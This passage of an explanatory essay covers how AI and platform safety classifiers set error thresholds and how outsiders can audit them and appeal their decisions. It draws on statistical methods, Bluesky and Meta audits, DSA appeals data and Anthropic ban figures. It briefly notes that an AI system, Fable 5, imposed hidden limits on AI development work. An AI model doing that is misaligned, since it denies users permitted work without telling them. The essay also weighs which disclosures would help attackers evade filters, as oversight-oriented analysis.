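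Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure of meeting the 5% limit. It sets aside 1,000 harmless posts that it didn't use in training. The obvious approach is to choose the threshold that flags 50 of them. But the sample might happen to be unusually easy, and the true rate would exceed 5% about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in a simulation and offers a stricter rule. With n posts, a limit of α and an acceptable chance δ of breaking it, the number of flagged posts can be at most the largest m for which

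Σ (from j = 0 to m) C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j) ≤ δ.

The left side is the chance of seeing m or fewer flags if the true rate is exactly α. For 1,000 posts, m is 38, so the company chooses the threshold that flags 38 of them, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

The sample must contain at least 59 posts, and with only 59, the classifier may not flag any of them. The company could also limit misses instead of false positives. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 1% of harmful requests, it would need at least 299 harmful examples, which may be hard to find for a rare harm. The method has defaults too, and *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both α and δ to 10% unless the user changes them.

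The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that future posts resemble the sample. According to *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), mislabeled examples can make the method far too cautious about flagging posts. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 "harmless" posts are actually harmful and score very high. They take up 20 of the 38 permitted flags, so the threshold rises and the classifier misses more harmful posts. A single limit for everyone can also hide large differences between groups. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines the limit with a fairness constraint to address this.

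Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise in exchange for using more of the permitted errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee that the error rate will be within the limit on average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure. If a company wants to miss at most 5% of harmful requests and tests a classifier on n of them, it picks the least strict threshold for which

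(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 1,000 harmful examples, this permits 49 misses, while the Neyman-Pearson rule permits only 38. In one test, researchers set a 10% limit on how much of each polyp a medical image model could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it. A company that will set its threshold only once may therefore prefer the Neyman-Pearson guarantee.

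The original method also requires that making the system stricter never increases the error being controlled. Misses meet this requirement, but the share of removals that are wrong can rise or fall as the threshold moves. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) develop guarantees for errors that don't meet the requirement.

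Attackers are a harder problem because they deliberately make future requests unlike the test examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address this by counting the worst result over a defined set of changes. If engineers have 50 ways of disguising a request, they can count the request as a miss when any disguised version gets through. The guarantee then covers those 50 disguises, but not new ones that attackers invent.

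Wikimedia's use of a single limit shows how much it can leave undecided. To choose thresholds for a list of edits that people would review, its engineers applied a 15% false-positive rate to dozens of Wikipedias. The counts in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, which treat an edit as bad if someone reverted it, give these results for four of them:

| Wikipedia | Threshold | Bad edits caught | Flagged edits that were bad |
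|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% | 23% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 80% | 1% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |

Reviewers of German and Urdu edits would catch the same share of bad edits, but the German reviewers would read five or six flagged edits to find each bad edit, and the Urdu reviewers would read about 100. Malay Wikipedia would have to accept far more false alarms to catch 80% of bad edits. It seems unlikely that all these communities would have chosen 15% if they had seen the table.

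With enough information, a team can calculate the cost ratio implied by its limit on false alarms. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The most accurate threshold is 1, which wrongly flags 15.9% of the negative cases, and a 5% limit moves it to 1.65. If the two groups' scores form equally wide bell curves around 0 and 2, the limit raises misses from about 16% to 36%. A threshold of 1.65 is then best only for someone who thinks a false alarm is about 3.7 times as bad as a miss. A team that publishes its limit should publish the ratio too, because people who can't tell whether a 5% limit is strict or lenient may immediately object to the ratio.

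### Comparing a range of ratios

Doctors often have to choose a test without agreeing on exactly how bad each error is. Decision curves show which option is best at each cost ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

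The curve plots a test's net benefit, which is the number of correct catches minus the number of false alarms, after converting false alarms into the same units. With a cost ratio of R, each false alarm cancels 1/R of a catch:

net benefit = catches − false alarms / R.

(The usual version divides everything by the number of cases.) For Settings A and B in the million-request example, with "block nothing" and "block everything" for comparison, the results are:

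| Cost ratio | Block nothing | Setting B | Setting A | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 0 | −20 | −905 | −199,880 |
| 100 to 1 | 0 | 75 | 45 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0 | 79.5 | 90 | −900 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0 | 80 | 95 | 99 |

If the ratio is below about 6 to 1, the company should have no filter. Setting B is best between about 6 to 1 and 300 to 1, and Setting A is best between 300 to 1 and about 199,000 to 1. Above that, the company should block everything, which in practice means closing the service. A team whose estimates all fall within one of these ranges doesn't need to agree on an exact ratio. But estimates from 50 to 5,000 span both settings, so a team with that spread has to keep discussing the ratio or build a better classifier.

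A team should set its range of cost ratios before seeing the results, since it could otherwise pick one that favors its preferred model. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* sets its range in advance for a model that would send suspicious samples for further checks, treating a missed cancer as between about 2.3 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses ratios from 1 to 19 for a classifier that screens for opioid misuse. AI companies could publish the same analysis for their filters, although they would need a much wider range and a realistic estimate of how common harmful requests are.

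### Unstable answers and catastrophic harms

People's answers to survey questions about the cost ratio are unstable. SocialNet's users supported ratios from 0.87 to 1.7, depending on the scale and the calculation, and a different description of the penalty might have moved them further. This is a good reason not to put a single survey average into a training script, but a range is enough for reading a decision curve. If every plausible version of a survey puts the ratio between 0.5 and 5, Setting A and Setting B are both ruled out for the harm in question. The instability matters only if the best option changes within the range.

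Catastrophic risks are harder to weigh. Hardly anyone can say whether a pandemic is ten million or ten billion times as bad as a refused biology question, and a scale from 1 to 100 can't express a ratio above 100. A survey would also ask people to guess how likely a missed request is to cause a pandemic, which experts should estimate instead.

It would be better to separate the question of how likely an attack is from the question of how much of users' time is worth losing to prevent one. Suppose each wrongful block wastes ten minutes. Moving from Setting B to Setting A then wastes 750 more hours for every million requests and stops 15 more harmful ones. If experts think that one in 10,000 of those harmful requests would have led to a mass-casualty attack, preventing one attack takes 500,000 hours of users' time, or about 250 working years. Most people would probably accept that. If the chance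 is one in ten million, it takes 250,000 working years, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept it. A panel of citizens could discuss this choice after hearing from biosecurity experts and from biologists whose work the filter interrupts. Their answer would still be rough, but the company's engineers have no better way to weigh a catastrophe against users' time.

### A record of the decision

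Whichever method a company uses, it can write down the result in a paragraph. Here is an invented record for the million-request example:

> On March 2, Ana Ruiz, the head of safeguards, chose Setting A (a threshold of 0.02, with no class weight) over Setting B (0.15) for the biology filter. The filter sends flagged requests to a weaker model and does not affect users' accounts. Per million requests, the team expects Setting A to catch 95 of 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000, and Setting B to catch 80 and wrongly flag about 500. Setting A is therefore better only if a miss is more than 300 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Ruiz judged that it is at least 2,000 times as bad, because outside experts thought a miss could occasionally help someone cause mass deaths. The number of harmful requests is uncertain. If it is only 30 per million, the break-even ratio rises to 1,000, and Setting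 A is still better. Four of the nine biologists the team consulted preferred Setting B. The false-positive rate is twice as high for requests in Spanish, and the team is collecting more Spanish examples. Ruiz will review the decision by September 1, or sooner if wrongful flags exceed 7,000 per million requests.

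## How the error trade-off can be audited and appealed

In the invented record for the biology filter, Ana Ruiz's team expects Setting A to catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests in every million and to wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones. An outside auditor could check the number of wrong flags in a few days, but the number of catches is much harder to check because nobody knows which of the unflagged requests are harmful.

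### Counting each kind of error

All the wrongful blocks are among the roughly 5,095 requests that the filter flagged. If experts read a random 1,000 of them, they should find about 19 harmful ones. The auditor's estimate of wrongful blocks from this sample would usually be within about 40 of the true number.

The five misses are among about 995,000 unflagged requests, so a random sample of 10,000 has about a 95% chance of containing none of them. If 0.03% of the unflagged requests (about 300) were harmful, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. A sample with no misses is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 300 misses overall, and recall could be as low as 24%.

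Reading more requests improves an audit's estimate only slowly when harmful ones are rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that estimating the share of harmful items to within 20% of its true value takes about 9,500 random items if 1% are harmful, and about 96,000 if 0.1% are. By the same formula, a rate of five in 995,000 would require about 19 million items, far more than the filter handled.

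Outsiders may find wrongful blocks harder to count than misses, because platforms delete what they block. Wei and colleagues measured how many personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit forums. Records of deleted comments were incomplete, so the researchers had to assume that every deletion was correct. They estimated that moderators of the politics forum had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks, but they could not estimate how many harmless comments the moderators had removed.

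### Finding more of the misses

An auditor can sample more heavily where misses are likely. One method is to sort the unflagged requests into bands by score, read a random sample from each band, and multiply the harmful share of each sample by the size of its band to estimate how many harmful requests were missed. Wei and colleagues tried this on a simple keyword filter for comments on news sites. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of toxic comments. By their formula, an auditor would need to read about 2,250 random comments to estimate that share as between 29% and 38%. Sampling by score reduced the reading by up to half.

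*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Using score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 over 1,000 repeated samples.

The method works less well when harm is extremely rare. Suppose four of the filter's five misses are in a band of 5,000 requests that scored just below the threshold, and the fifth is among the other 990,000. An auditor who reads the whole band and 5,000 of the others will find four misses and probably not the fifth. The auditor still couldn't rule out a total of about 600 misses, twice as many as with the simple random sample, because fewer low-scoring requests were read. If the auditor does find the fifth miss, it counts as 198 misses, and the estimate rises from 4 to 202.

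*Agile Modeling* (2023) notes the same problem of extremely large weights in the lowest band and leaves the weights out. This makes the figures steadier, but they no longer estimate the error rate in real traffic. A well-disguised attack would also fall in the lowest band.

Planted test cases avoid the search. The auditor submits requests already known to be harmful and counts how many get through. With 1,000 of them, the auditor could measure a 5% miss rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. HateCheck, for example, is a public set of 3,728 validated cases for testing hate speech classifiers. But the measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of request the auditor thought of, and a company can train its classifier on a published test. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines how platforms could manipulate a published audit in this way. Auditors should therefore keep some cases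 secret and replace them regularly.

Whichever sample the auditor uses, people outside the company should label at least part of it without seeing the classifier's decisions. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) did this with 790 short video clips and 50 participants, at least three of whom judged each clip. The participants mostly agreed on what to block, but the automatic labeler's measured recall still depended on how arguable cases were counted, and rose to 87.1% when they were counted as safe. An audit should report recall both with and without counting these cases as safe.

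### An audit of Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a log of the labels its moderation service puts on posts. Most of these labels hide a post or add a warning instead of deleting it, so outsiders can look for both kinds of error. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) looks for both in the labels from 2025.

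To measure precision, the researchers read 1,000 labeled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. The sample had about equal numbers of posts for each of nine labels, although Bluesky applied some labels far more often than others. About 71% of the labels Bluesky applied were for pornography, and the researchers agreed with every one of those in the sample. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 95%.

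Agreement was lowest for posts labeled "rude", at 51%. Nearly all of these were replies, and the researchers read them without the rest of the conversation, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the researchers' own. Independent labelers need to see the same context as the moderators they are checking.

To measure recall, the researchers read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labeled six of them, so recall was 22%, but with only 27 harmful posts the true figure could be from about 9% to 42%. Bluesky had labeled six of the ten posts with kinds of harm it labels automatically, and none of the other 17, which were of kinds that staff usually label after a report. A random sample worked here only because harmful posts were fairly common, at 2.7%.

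Singh and colleagues could also investigate why Bluesky's automated system missed images, because Bluesky has published the rules that turn scores from a company called Hive into labels. A self-harm score of at least 0.96, for example, triggers the self-harm label. The researchers searched for images that resembled labeled ones and found 36 harmful images that Bluesky had missed. Of these, 22 had a relevant score between 0.55 and the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only in categories that Bluesky's rules ignore, so lowering the existing thresholds slightly would not have caught them. The published rules date from 2024 and may have changed, but they reproduced 93% of the actual labels in a test.

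### Other audits and tests

Few other published tests of deployed systems measure both kinds of error. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra does, but it counts the model's own refusals together with the filters' blocks. No government appears to have published a test of a deployed safety classifier that measures both.

The yearly audits that EU law requires mostly concern whether platforms met their legal duties. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), 79% of the auditors' opinions in the second year were positive, up from 72% in the first. A positive opinion doesn't measure how many posts a platform wrongly removed or left up. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also points out that some platforms set their own benchmarks for compliance.

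Platforms also choose their auditors. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers. X then hired a different firm. X may have had other reasons for switching, but an auditor who knows they could lose a client by criticizing it has an incentive to be lenient.

### What an auditor needs

To check a classifier's trade-off, and not just its paperwork, an auditor needs:

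- The scores of both flagged and unflagged requests, without which sampling by band is impossible.
- Every threshold, including those of any cheaper classifiers that screen requests first.
- The labeling rules and the training of the people who apply them. The measured share of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).
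- A dated history of changes and faults. Meta also disclosed a bug that more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in the same quarter. An auditor who sampled a different week would have missed it.
- Results by group, with the number of cases behind each. The test set in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a video classifier, had 200 safe videos: 142 in Vietnamese, 46 in English and 12 in no detected language. With 12 videos, a single wrongful flag moves the false-positive rate by about eight percentage points.

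The training weight is useful only alongside the other disclosed information, because the threshold can cancel its effect. With a training weight of 20 and a threshold of 0.95, for example, the two kinds of error count about equally. A regulator who required companies to publish only their loss weights would learn very little about how strict their filters are.

### Appeals as a remedy

Appeals correct many mistakes. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

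Users who lose an appeal to a platform can go to an outside body, but it may not be able to help. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one such body's work from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but it received the content it needed from platforms in fewer than 150 of them. In most of the others, it ruled for the user by default, and platforms were free to ignore those rulings. The Centre doesn't handle cases about child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't have helped a parent in Mark's position.

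Even a decision on the merits may not change the outcome. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* gives figures from another body, User Rights, whose recommendations matched the final outcome in close to 90% of cases for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

Many users never get as far as an appeal. HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025) describes platforms that give incomplete feedback or no reference number, and some that offer no way to complain. Users also can't appeal a block they don't know about, which was one problem with Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development.

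Misses usually go unappealed too. Someone who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot won't report it, and the eventual victims don't know that the conversation took place. Public posts are an exception because other people can see them. About 39% of the disputes Appeals Centre Europe accepted were about posts a platform had left up. Campaign groups that look for hate speech submitted many of these disputes, so they are better evidence about hate speech than about other harms.

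### Appeals as data

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. The rate was 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts left up. Including its default rulings would raise the overall figure to 88%. People choose which decisions to dispute, so neither overall figure is a platform's error rate.

Anthropic's figures for banned accounts illustrate how much this matters. They come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its 2026 update:

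| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. If all the unappealed bans were right, the total is about 42,000, which is probably too low because some wrongly banned people give up or open another account.

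The rise in successful appeals from 3% to 11% is also ambiguous. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The bans cover every kind of policy violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country, so they are a poor measure of Anthropic's misuse classifiers.

Appeals can still show that a company missed its own target. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, give the example of a platform that promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts. If it reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, and the reversals are correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few people appealed. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken.

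User reports similarly put an upper bound on recall. If they lead the same platform to remove another 140,000 posts that its systems had missed, recall is at most about 88%, even if all one million original removals were correct.

These calculations require the platform to match each reversal to the original set of removals, and to judge appeals on the same evidence and by the same standard. Anthropic's table doesn't allow that matching, because an appeal that succeeded in January could concern a ban from December. The calculations also require a target set in advance, which the Digital Services Act doesn't mandate. They can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it. As Agarwal and colleagues note, a company could hide the evidence by granting fewer appeals.

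Some removals never enter the appeals data because they can't be appealed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that people can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns". That exception may be sensible, but it excludes from appeal some of the most serious accusations, where a mistake does the most damage to an innocent person.

### Whether disclosure helps evaders

Companies can object that details that help an auditor also help an attacker. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for comparing content moderation models, concedes that its results could help someone find a model that under-flags a particular harm. Its defense is that the models and test data are already public, which is not true of an AI company's private filter.

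How much a published detail helps an attacker depends on what they can already do. Someone who can't see scores gains little from learning that the threshold is 0.3, because they can already see whether each request is refused. The threshold is more useful to someone who can run the classifier themselves and try variations without risking a ban. Miss rates broken down by topic or language could help an attacker more than the threshold, because they show which topic or language to try first. An overall false-positive rate is almost useless to an attacker.

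Companies have three main options:

| Option | What outsiders can check | Help to evaders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules, thresholds and decisions | Both errors, and often their causes | Considerable if attackers can run the classifier | Exposes private content if applied to conversations |
| Give vetted auditors access | Only the auditors can check the details | Little, unless someone leaks them | The public must trust the auditors |
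| Publish error rates without thresholds | The stated results, but not how they arose | Little for overall rates | The company controls the samples and labels |

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Meta had earlier described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be accurate because they have different denominators, but 0.1% of 200 billion posts would still be 200 million wrongful removals. Meta also estimates how much violating content people see, which is evidence of what its enforcement misses but doesn't measure recall. Outsiders can't check that estimate or the precision figures without the samples behind them.

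For insults and pornography, Bluesky's openness seems worth the risk, because an evader gains little and a miss is rarely catastrophic. For a filter against biological weapons, the company should publish its estimate of the base rate, and its overall error rates at the chosen setting and at the nearest alternative. It should give the thresholds and known weak spots only to vetted auditors chosen by someone else. To look for misses, the auditors would still have to read many private conversations, nearly all from innocent users. Planting test cases and sampling by score band can reduce that intrusion, but an auditor who reads none of the low-scoring conversations can't discover harmful ones that the classifier confidently rated as safe.
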